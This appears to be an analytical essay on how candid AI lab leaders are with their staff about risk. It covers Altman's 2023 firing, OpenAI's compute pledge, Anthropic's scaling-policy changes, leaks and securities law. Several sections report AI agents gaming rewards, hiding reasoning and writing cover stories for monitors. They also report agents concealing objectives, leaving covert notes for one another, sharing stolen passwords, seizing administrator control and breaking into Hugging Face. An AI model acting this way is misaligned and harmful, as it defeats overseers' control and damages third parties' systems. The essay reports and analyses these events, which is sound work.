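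Dwyer's answer deserved a better reception because it included a rule that developers should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep the models under control. A rule like this is more useful than a percentage, provided the company follows it.

### The opposite complaint

Seven weeks later, Axios published claims that OpenAI was not meeting that standard. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some people wanted the companies to keep such models for internal use, while others wanted them to stop training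 new ones.

The sources gave technical reasons. Models that learn by trial and error get better at gaming their rewards, including by getting around safety guardrails. The most advanced models had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or writing a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

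Mills also reported that employees who knew what releasing the models would involve feared executives would choose profits over safety, and that "multiple" employees of frontier companies felt executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. The whole story had two dozen sources, but as few as three or four of them may have called executives out of touch. Mills did not say which executives they meant or at which company.

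An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson addressed the accusation that executives were out of touch, but Anthropic's accepted part of the employees' case, that a model can be dangerous even if nobody outside the company can use it.

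### What leaders have said in public

Showing that leaders soften their words would require comparing what the same person said in private and in public at about the same time. Almost none of the private statements are available. The public statements go back more than a decade, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, has compiled many of them by company, up to late 2025. Most of the statements below come from its record; Amodei's comes from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

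| Leader | Year | Public statement |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2015 | AI will "probably, most likely" lead to the end of the world |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2023 | Warned of "lights out for all of us" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2025 | Living through the change will feel "impressive but manageable" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2014 | AI is humanity's "biggest existential threat" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2023 | The chance that AI kills everyone is "above zero" |
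| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |

Altman's tone changed the most. In 2023 he asked US senators for federal licensing and outside audits, but in 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute said he had tempered his warnings. In September 2026 he told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, and Axios counted him among the OpenAI leaders warning that AI was entering a scary, uncontrollable phase.

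Altman may have changed his mind twice. In 2025 he justified his optimism by saying that society is resilient and adapts quickly, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 gave him a reason to worry again. Or his estimate of the risk may have stayed much the same while he adjusted his words for investors and legislators. If any leader's record fits Coxon's description, it is Altman's in 2025, and the best test would be what he told OpenAI's employees that year.

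Amodei's record fits less well. A year before Coxon accused executives of softening their words, he had publicly put the chance of a "really, really bad" outcome at 25%, a higher number than Hubinger's. The two figures could express the same belief. If Amodei thought that 40% of those outcomes would kill everyone, his 25% would imply a 10% chance of extinction (0.25 × 0.4), though without Hubinger's ten-year limit. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) blurs the difference between a very bad outcome and extinction. It gives Amodei's figure as 10–25% and defines it as the probability that AI destroys humanity.

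At Google, the public message depends on who is speaking. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has compared the risks of AI to climate change and called deception by AI models "incredibly dangerous". His boss, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, said at a 2025 summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out". An employee who heard both would find it hard to tell what the company thinks. At Meta, Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, dismissed talk of existential risk as "complete B.S.", so leaders there may not be hiding any greater concern from the public.

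Hubinger's figure was not unusual among experts. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers found that the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked about losing control of advanced AI. But these numbers mean different things to different listeners. Inside a lab, as Axios explained, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while most people would hear it as they would a one in ten chance of a plane crash. A leader who gives both audiences the same figure may therefore frighten the public more, and one who expects this might choose milder words in public just to leave both with the same impression.

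### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic gave its most formal public account of the danger on 26 October 2026, when it filed the prospectus for its stock market listing. It warned that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused or weaponised them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 pages of risk factors in SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic acknowledged that concern about existential risk existed even "within our organization".

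In more specific passages, Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result", Nolan reported. It also wrote that abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, linked this admission to the company's acknowledgement that its success depends on building the most capable models.

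This language hardly seems softened, but it comes from a prospectus. US law requires companies to disclose what could hurt investors, so lawyers have every reason to list too many dangers rather than omit one. Extinction therefore appears alongside staff turnover and local opposition to data centres. The quoted warnings describe what "could" or "may" happen, without giving probabilities. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged its accuracy.

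So the prospectus is strong evidence of what Anthropic's leaders were willing to say in public by October, but only weak evidence of how likely they think the risks it describes are. It also can't show that they would have volunteered the warning without Coxon. The company had filed a confidential version in June, but the press first reported the existential-risk wording three weeks after the resignation, in articles such as The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

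### Frightened and out of touch?

Both accusations could be true, but of different people. "Executives" covers everyone from a chief scientist to a head of sales, and Marks was describing a general tendency, which allows for many exceptions. Coxon himself thought the two companies differed in how well their staff understood the danger.

They could also be true of the same person thinking about different risks. Hubinger stressed that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that helps to build its successors, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A chief executive could share that fear and still feel relaxed about next month's model. A researcher who had just watched that model produce a cover story would think the executive badly out of touch, while a colleague who had talked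 to the same executive about the next decade would think the executive was terrified.

"Out of touch" might mean that executives don't know what researchers are seeing, or that they know and give it too little weight. The evidence suggests that at least the top executives know. A month before the unnamed employees described models that hide their reasoning, Anthropic had told investors that its models were concealing their objectives. Pachocki had given a similar warning in his September essay. The same week, OpenAI added its former alignment chief Paul Christiano to its board. Axios reported that Christiano expected humanity to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if anyone built it before alignment methods became more robust.

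An executive can sign a document without taking it in, but the fear that executives would put profits first suggests that the employees were mainly complaining about priorities. If so, telling leaders more about the dangers will do little to satisfy the employees. Coxon similarly thought that everyone at Anthropic understood the danger but carried on because they were more afraid of what a less careful rival would do. He thought this reasoning could go too far, and told Mills of what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

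### Who talks to reporters?

Anonymous sources are not a random sample of employees. Suppose two labs have 5,000 staff between them, and 5% think that executives are out of touch. If one in ten of those 250 people talked to a reporter, and one in 200 of the other employees did, the reporter would hear from 25 critics and about 24 others. About half the sources would then hold a view that only 5% of employees share.

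The critics may still be right. The few people who have tested an unreleased model are best placed to judge it, and they are also the most likely to be alarmed enough to call a journalist. But Mills's November report can't show how common the complaint is. Better evidence that worry about speed is widespread comes from a public letter in July, in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, some of them senior, asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. However, that letter was about the pace of research, and a person could support it while thinking that their own chief executive fully understood the danger.

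The named statements also have a selection problem. The public heard from only a handful of Anthropic's employees, and colleagues who thought Coxon was exaggerating had little to gain by saying so under the most widely read post of the week. According to paddo, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the response a preference cascade, in which people reveal what they privately think once they see others do it. Cascades can also make a group look more united than it is, because those who disagree stay quiet.

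### Is the alarm good for business?

Some critics distrust these warnings altogether. They argue that a company that calls its product powerful enough to end the world is advertising that power, which raises its valuation. They also argue that alarm invites regulation, and that rules that are expensive to follow protect large companies from smaller rivals. If the critics are right, leaders are less afraid than they sound, and both groups of employees have misread them.

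They have some evidence. Coxon resigned weeks before a planned listing that could have valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion, and Ortutay observed that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is in some ways the company's main selling point. The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, so someone had also organised the publicity. Three days later, Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that the alarm had produced calls for regulation.

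This is a weak explanation of Coxon's own conduct. People who resign often arrange press coverage, and he had given up his Anthropic shares. The warnings may not have helped Anthropic either. They may have complicated the listing, according to The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*. Many outsiders thought Hubinger's post was a public relations blunder.

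The argument about regulation is stronger, because Anthropic and OpenAI do say that their most advanced products need it. But much of what politicians proposed would be bad for incumbents. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and New York's council considered letting whistleblowers collect part of the fines that AI companies pay. In late September, the White House actually gave the companies a set of voluntary steps that, in Izaguirre's words, "largely allows them to self-police". Altman sounded most optimistic in 2025, when he also opposed government approval. Critics may therefore have the link between regulation and tone backwards, because a leader who doesn't want rules has a reason to sound calm.

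A company can profit from a warning that its leaders sincerely believe, so a profit motive doesn't prove that the warning is insincere. If leaders exaggerate the danger as marketing, they should sound more worried in public than at work. A leaked memo in which executives privately called the danger overblown would be strong evidence for the critics. Coxon instead described leaders who sounded more worried at work than in public, and Axios had spent months talking to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI who sounded "increasingly spooked".

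## When have staff been told too little, too late, or something that later changed?

Outsiders can rarely compare what a lab's leaders knew with what they told people at the time. Court testimony, incident reports and old versions of company policies allow a partial comparison for a few episodes.

Staff may learn something late because leaders withheld it or because leaders didn't know it themselves. Leaders may also make a commitment sincerely and drop it when circumstances change. The best evidence for telling these cases apart is usually the dates when leaders learned something and when they told staff.

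### Why did OpenAI's board fire Altman?

The board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. OpenAI (2023) gave one reason in its announcement, without an example: he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it hard for directors to do their job.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo built largely from screenshots supplied by Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In court in 2026, he confirmed that he had accused Sam Altman in the memo of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In an earlier deposition, Sutskever said he sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak.

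Staff heard much less. Sutskever told a company-wide meeting that the board had acted "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks). Some employees took this to mean that Altman had been moving too fast. On Saturday, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told them that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices, and called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Emmett Shear, whom the board made interim chief executive on Sunday, also ruled out a specific disagreement over safety. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, which collected these statements, argued that they all but exonerated Altman.

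Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's independent directors, testified that the board heard reports of Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, phoning staff to tell them "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). This is second-hand evidence, but if the reports were right, Altman was giving employees a simple story about his firing while the board was giving them a vague one.

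The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that by Monday night, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and brought Altman back. According to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, the letter complained that the board had "never provided any written evidence" for its allegations. The board did have written evidence, but the employees had not seen it.

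Two of the people who knew most about the complaints also wanted Altman back. Sutskever, who had written the accusations himself, signed the letter and later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati testified that Altman had at times deceived her, but that she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). So the 97% who signed did not necessarily think the board had its facts wrong, and most of them couldn't know whether it did.

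### What the directors said later

In May 2024, Helen Toner, another of the independent directors, publicly accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years and sometimes lying to it outright. She said the directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," according to a podcast interview quoted by Fortune (2024).

Toner repeated this when she testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, who was also on the board at the time of the launch, told the court that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication to directors. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for one of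 Musk's companies and has four children with him. Toner has no such tie to Musk, but she has an interest in defending her own decision.

In an example more directly related to safety, Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had said a new model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need to go before OpenAI's internal safety board. The model was nearly ready for release. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, and found that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, which relayed a report by The Verge.

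Murati was there and testified under oath, but much of the other evidence for the story also came from her. Sutskever put it in his memo because she had told him. He did not ask Kwon, and he admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He also said he had since learned how much first-hand knowledge matters. At the trial, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review. An expert on nonprofits called such conduct unacceptable, but he was assuming the lawyer could prove it.

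Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled the board.

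The law firm WilmerHale had earlier conducted the only outside investigation of the firing, reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that the board's original statement had accurately given its reasons. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". A committee of the new board had commissioned the review, and the board gave Altman back his seat on the day it announced the results.

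WilmerHale's finding on safety and Murati's example can both be right. If the directors stopped trusting Altman partly because he had said something false about a safety review, they were concerned about his honesty, including his honesty about safety. Lightcap told employees that the firing had nothing to do with safety practices, so they would not have guessed that such a complaint existed.

### The 20% pledge

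In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, so this was a promise to staff as well as to the public.

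Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. The report cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who were anonymous and may have been disappointed by its treatment. But Leike, who resigned that month, made much the same complaint under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

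The pledge left OpenAI a lot of leeway. It covered 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023, an amount that stayed fixed as the company grew. If OpenAI's total tripled every year, the pledged amount would fall from 20% of the total to about 7% after one year, 2% after two and less than 1% after three. Because the pledge covered four years, the company could also have given the team very little in the first year and still claimed that the rest was coming.

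A researcher who heard "20%" in July 2023 would probably have expected a fifth of the company's chips. If leaders meant a smaller amount, or meant to provide it later, they could have said so in one sentence. The reported refusals are harder to explain away, because a team that is repeatedly refused computing power learns something about the company's priorities, even if the pledge technically allowed the refusals.

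OpenAI then dissolved the Superalignment team, in May 2024 according to news reports at the time. The Mendocino Voice gives a later date in its account of 2026 testimony by Rosie Campbell, who worked on a separate team preparing for the risks of AGI. It reports her saying that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve both her team and Superalignment. Either one of the dates is wrong, or Campbell or the reporter conflated two events.

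No published records show whether leaders knew in July 2023 that they would not deliver the computing power, which would make the pledge deceptive, or meant it and changed their priorities when ChatGPT's customers were using every chip the company could get. If they changed their priorities, the remaining question is how soon they told the team.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. In it, the company told staff more clearly than most companies have what would make it stop. It promised to pause scaling up its models, hold back new ones, or both, if its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

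Version 3, in force from 24 February 2026, removed much of that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap for the company and rules for its risk reports. One recommendation is that developers of sufficiently capable models provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic promises to "strive to advance" the recommendations, but not to follow them regardless of what other developers do. Some of them were unilateral commitments in the old policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The new policy separately lists the safeguards that Anthropic still commits to on its own.

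In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz interpreted the policy to mean that Anthropic was no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, explained the reasoning in a blog post. Supporters of the change argued that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful rivals would overtake it and the world might be no safer. They also argued that a pause announced before the danger was obvious could look like a false alarm, and that a rule forcing a company to stop at a certain threshold gives its staff a reason to conclude that no model has reached it. This last argument, about candour, is a good one, because a researcher whose test result could halt the company faces pressure that a researcher writing an ordinary risk report does not.

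In its account of version 3, Anthropic also credited the old policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. It added that the principles behind such frameworks had informed early AI laws, including California's and New York's. Supporters could therefore present version 3 as a move toward relying on governments rather than one company's voluntary restraint. But Anthropic gave up its own commitment before anything had replaced it, since nobody had yet required all the labs to pause together.

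It is much less clear how Anthropic's staff learned that the pause promise had been dropped than how the public did. Employees could challenge Amodei about it at his fortnightly talks or in his Slack notebook, but objecting is worth less once a decision has been made. Someone who had joined because of the promise and learned from the website that it was gone would have a stronger complaint than someone who had argued over a draft.

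Amodei defended the decision in October, after the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of nine reasons he doubted Anthropic's intentions. The list included version 3 and a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei called both changes necessary for flexibility. Amodei's broader argument was the "race to the top", his name for building AI responsibly and so raising standards across the industry. He wrote that this works far better for a company at the frontier. Constantin (2026) reported in *“I take responsibility”* that Amodei also listed safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as holding back its Mythos model for four months and refusing to sell to firms under Chinese control.

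These costs are decent evidence that Amodei is sincere, but they don't address Calvin's point about commitments. A company can make expensive safety decisions for years and still leave its staff unable to predict the next one. The race to the top is also an awkward basis for promises, because almost any promise to stop could make Anthropic lose its place at the frontier.

Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled some items on Calvin's list better. One was a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders' systems. Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked this back. The company changed its account of the facts, which is more worrying for staff than a change of policy because they need the facts to judge the policy.

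In an August 2026 letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Senator Sanders (2026) quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise and told them to "stand by your words". He did not mention that Anthropic had withdrawn the promise six months earlier. By the time of the letter, the policy had reached version 3.4, and employees who remembered the original could easily have made the same mistake.

Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had unilaterally stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He presented the pause as one of several voluntary steps in the essay announcing it, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. This was close to what the 2023 policy had promised for release, though not for training. Under the old policy, staff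 could have worked out in advance when a pause was due, but now they have to wait for Amodei to decide.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in?

Of these cases, the break-in at Hugging Face has the clearest timeline, because OpenAI published a technical report on it in late August 2026. The trouble began in May. AI agents in training runs had no proper way to reach the internet, so they started leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, an internal service meant to supply them with software. The notes grew into a message board, where agents later shared stolen passwords and hacking techniques.

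| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders to a security alert traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory |
| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public that an unidentified AI agent had broken into its systems |
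| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |
| 26 August | Outside investigators published their findings |

On 27 June the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents overloaded and crashed Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaw it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day the agents found another way to communicate, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face.

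One OpenAI team saw the message board in use a month before the company's responders identified it on 27 June. OpenAI wrote that in early July the board's existence and significance were still "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". For several weeks, some employees knew more about it than their leaders did. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of these early signals could have triggered a quicker response.

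OpenAI's behaviour in mid-July fits its claim that it did not know it was behind the attack on Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. When Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI asked, as a worried customer, whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about stolen Hugging Face passwords it had found during its internal investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them because of the attack. OpenAI would have been unlikely to approach Hugging Face in this way if it had known it was responsible.

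Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report, made the delay sound more sinister than OpenAI's dates suggest. Ten days passed between the break-in and the public announcement. By OpenAI's account, it took most of that time to make the connection, then told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later.

Many OpenAI employees must have known on 20 July that something was badly wrong, because the company brought in teams from across the business and cut off outside network access for research jobs in the affected environment. It is less clear when leaders explained the cause to everyone else, and some employees may have learned it from the public post or the news.

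That first post gave few details. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the incident was likely to raise questions about disclosure standards. Three days after the announcement, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that the company was under growing pressure to explain how its models had got out. OpenAI then released more details in a late July update, the conference talk in early August and the technical report.

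OpenAI also changed its account of which models took part. It first said they were GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and an unnamed, more capable "pre-release model". In its late July update, it said that none of the models that broke into Hugging Face had been intended for public release, according to Fortune (2026). In its August report, it described the more capable model as a research prototype never meant for release, but again listed GPT-5.6 Sol as involved. Perhaps the late July statement referred to a test version of GPT-5.6. Even so, employees trying to explain the incident to friends or customers would have had trouble following the changes.

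OpenAI let outsiders investigate fairly quickly. Two staff members from METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. They found that roughly 700 agents had coordinated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart (InfoQ, *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved*, 2026). Two OpenAI researchers who had worked on the company's own inquiry lost their jobs that autumn, and they and OpenAI disagree about why (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

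METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was mainly about the agents, so OpenAI is the main source on what its own managers knew. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report had little self-reflection about decision-making or safety culture. The phrase about "leaders responsible for incident detection and response" also doesn't cover Altman or the research managers whose teams were running the tests.

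### Withholding, ignorance or a change of plan?

There is much less detail about a case from June 2026, when the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and staff were confused about what was happening. Anthropic's leaders may have had no warning, they may have known but been unable to discuss it, or they may have explained it badly.

| Case | Best description | What would change it |
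|---|---|---|
| The board's reasons for firing Altman | Withholding by the directors | Proof that they showed staff their evidence |
| Altman's dealings with the board | Withholding, if the former directors are right | Records showing that he had informed them |
| The 20% pledge | Cannot be classified | Records of what the team asked for and received |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | A commitment overtaken by events | Proof that leaders had privately given it up much earlier |
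| The Hugging Face break-in, before 20 July | Honest ignorance among leaders | A message showing that a senior leader understood sooner |
| The June 2026 order | Cannot be classified | The date Anthropic's leaders learned of it |

"Overtaken by events" is a generous description of Anthropic's change. The main event was that rivals kept building powerful models, and Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. A promise to pause alone only matters if competitors carry on, so Anthropic should have expected this situation. It may have hoped that other labs or governments would adopt similar rules before the promise became hard to keep. If so, staff would have been better off knowing in 2023 that the promise depended on this.

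Calling this "honest ignorance" also excuses OpenAI's leaders more than it seems to, because their own employees could have told them. Leaders can't be candid about a warning they never received, but they decide who reads the alerts and who has the authority to stop a test. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, the people who understood what the agents were doing treated it as something that could wait.

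## What reasons do leaders have for saying less?

Leaders who know about a danger can have honest reasons for not telling their staff everything they know. The most obvious is that somebody may pass the information to a reporter, which has happened to Dario Amodei at least twice.

### Leaks

In July 2025, WIRED obtained a Slack message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that the money would "enrich dictators" and, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a "pretty difficult principle to run a business on". Kurko (2025) described the plan as an ethical reversal in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*. The leak was awkward for Anthropic, but the message was a good example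 of candour because Amodei told staff what was wrong with his own decision.

The next leak did more damage. On 27 February 2026, the Pentagon said it would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the military use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day. Within hours, Amodei sent more than 2,000 employees a 1,600-word memo calling that deal "safety theater" (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as safety theater*). He also called Sam Altman's public statements "straight up lies" and OpenAI's staff "gullible" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). The Information, which broke the story on 4 March, later noted that Amodei had stayed calm in public even when a Pentagon official called him a liar.

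On 5 March, Amodei apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), saying that the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and was already out of date. The memo had jeopardised negotiations with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026). It also annoyed people who had supported Anthropic, since many OpenAI employees had signed open letters backing its position.

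Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor article *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, wrote that Amodei played the "wise professor" in Anthropic's early days, thinking aloud on Slack and trusting colleagues to keep it to themselves. Now the company is so big and powerful, he argued, that "every word uttered by its CEO is a potential news story". He thought the memo was bound to leak, and that it gained Amodei little because staff already knew his feelings from his public protest. If Albergotti is right, the chief executive of a company this large has to write to staff as though writing to the press.

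The defence secretary had announced the designation before Amodei wrote the memo, so the memo can't have caused the original decision. Albergotti's sources said only that it encouraged a furious administration to carry out its threat. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* blamed the political climate for the apology. That may be fair, but a chief executive still has to plan for that climate.

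The argument's bigger weakness is that neither leak is known to have exposed an estimate of catastrophic risk. Amodei got into trouble for insulting a rival and a president. He had already told the press that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", so a leaked memo repeating the figure would have revealed little.

But the apology raises a problem for staff, because Amodei had promised them his unfiltered views and then said that one unfiltered post was not what he really thought. Employees need to know which posts he would stand by a week later, and he could tell them by labeling his first reactions as such.

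### From a few hundred colleagues to 5,000

Anthropic had about 2,500 employees when Amodei described his fortnightly talks in February 2026. By November it had more than 5,000, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Even if nobody left in between, about half the staff had been there for less than ten months. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision.

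Amodei has reportedly worried about this too. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) relays an Axios report, based on one source, that he feared new hires were coming for the money and not the mission. Despite the headline, nothing in the story shows him calling anyone a rat or untrustworthy.

As a company grows, a memo to all employees becomes more likely to leak, even if the new employees are as trustworthy as the existing ones. If each reader independently has a one in 2,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 200 readers, 63% with 2,000 and 92% with 5,000.

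Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* that Amodei responds to growth by communicating constantly and avoiding "corpo speak", which he says keeps employees aligned. That may help people agree on the company's purpose, but it won't stop one person in 2,000 from leaking.

Leaders can instead share the most sensitive material with fewer people. According to *Anthropic's Record IPO Came With Four-Banker Teams, Six-Month Rival Bans* (Faisal, 2026), which relayed a Reuters report, Anthropic told some of the banks handling its share sale to put only four bankers on the deal. It also shared filings through a system that logged every page viewed and watermarked each copy. One person familiar with the deal thought Anthropic limited the teams because it feared leaks.

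Limiting who can read a document and logging who opens it work better for information that could affect a share price than for information about a safety problem. An employee who knows that the company logs every page they open might avoid a worrying test report. Limiting the report's audience also leaves fewer people who could spot a mistake in it.

### What securities law forbids

American securities law limits what companies can say to investors, and the limits change when a company sells shares to the public. Before filing a registration statement, a company generally cannot offer shares to the public. After filing, it must make most written offers through an official prospectus. Regulators can treat publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an illegal offer, so lawyers tell executives to say very little during this time, known as the quiet period.

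A planned stock market listing can give leaders a reason to say less. On 1 June, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement (Anthropic, 2026). It gave few details, adding that it had not set a price or a number of shares and that the notice was not an offer. The quiet ended in September, when Evan Hubinger posted about having no plan to align superintelligence. The State of AI, a commentary site, argued that companies impose discipline before a listing to prevent "exactly this kind of week".

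Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. As a listed company, it has to publish quarterly and annual reports, disclose certain major events promptly and avoid misleading investors, but it does not have to publish every executive's private opinion. Under Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), it also can't give important unpublished information to selected investors or analysts without giving it to everyone.

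Regulation FD applies to disclosures to people outside the company, so Amodei can still speak openly to employees. However, an employee who learns material, unpublished information may not trade on it or tip off someone else. Information is material if a reasonable investor would care about it. For uncertain events, US courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect, so even a 5% chance that the government will block the next model could be material.

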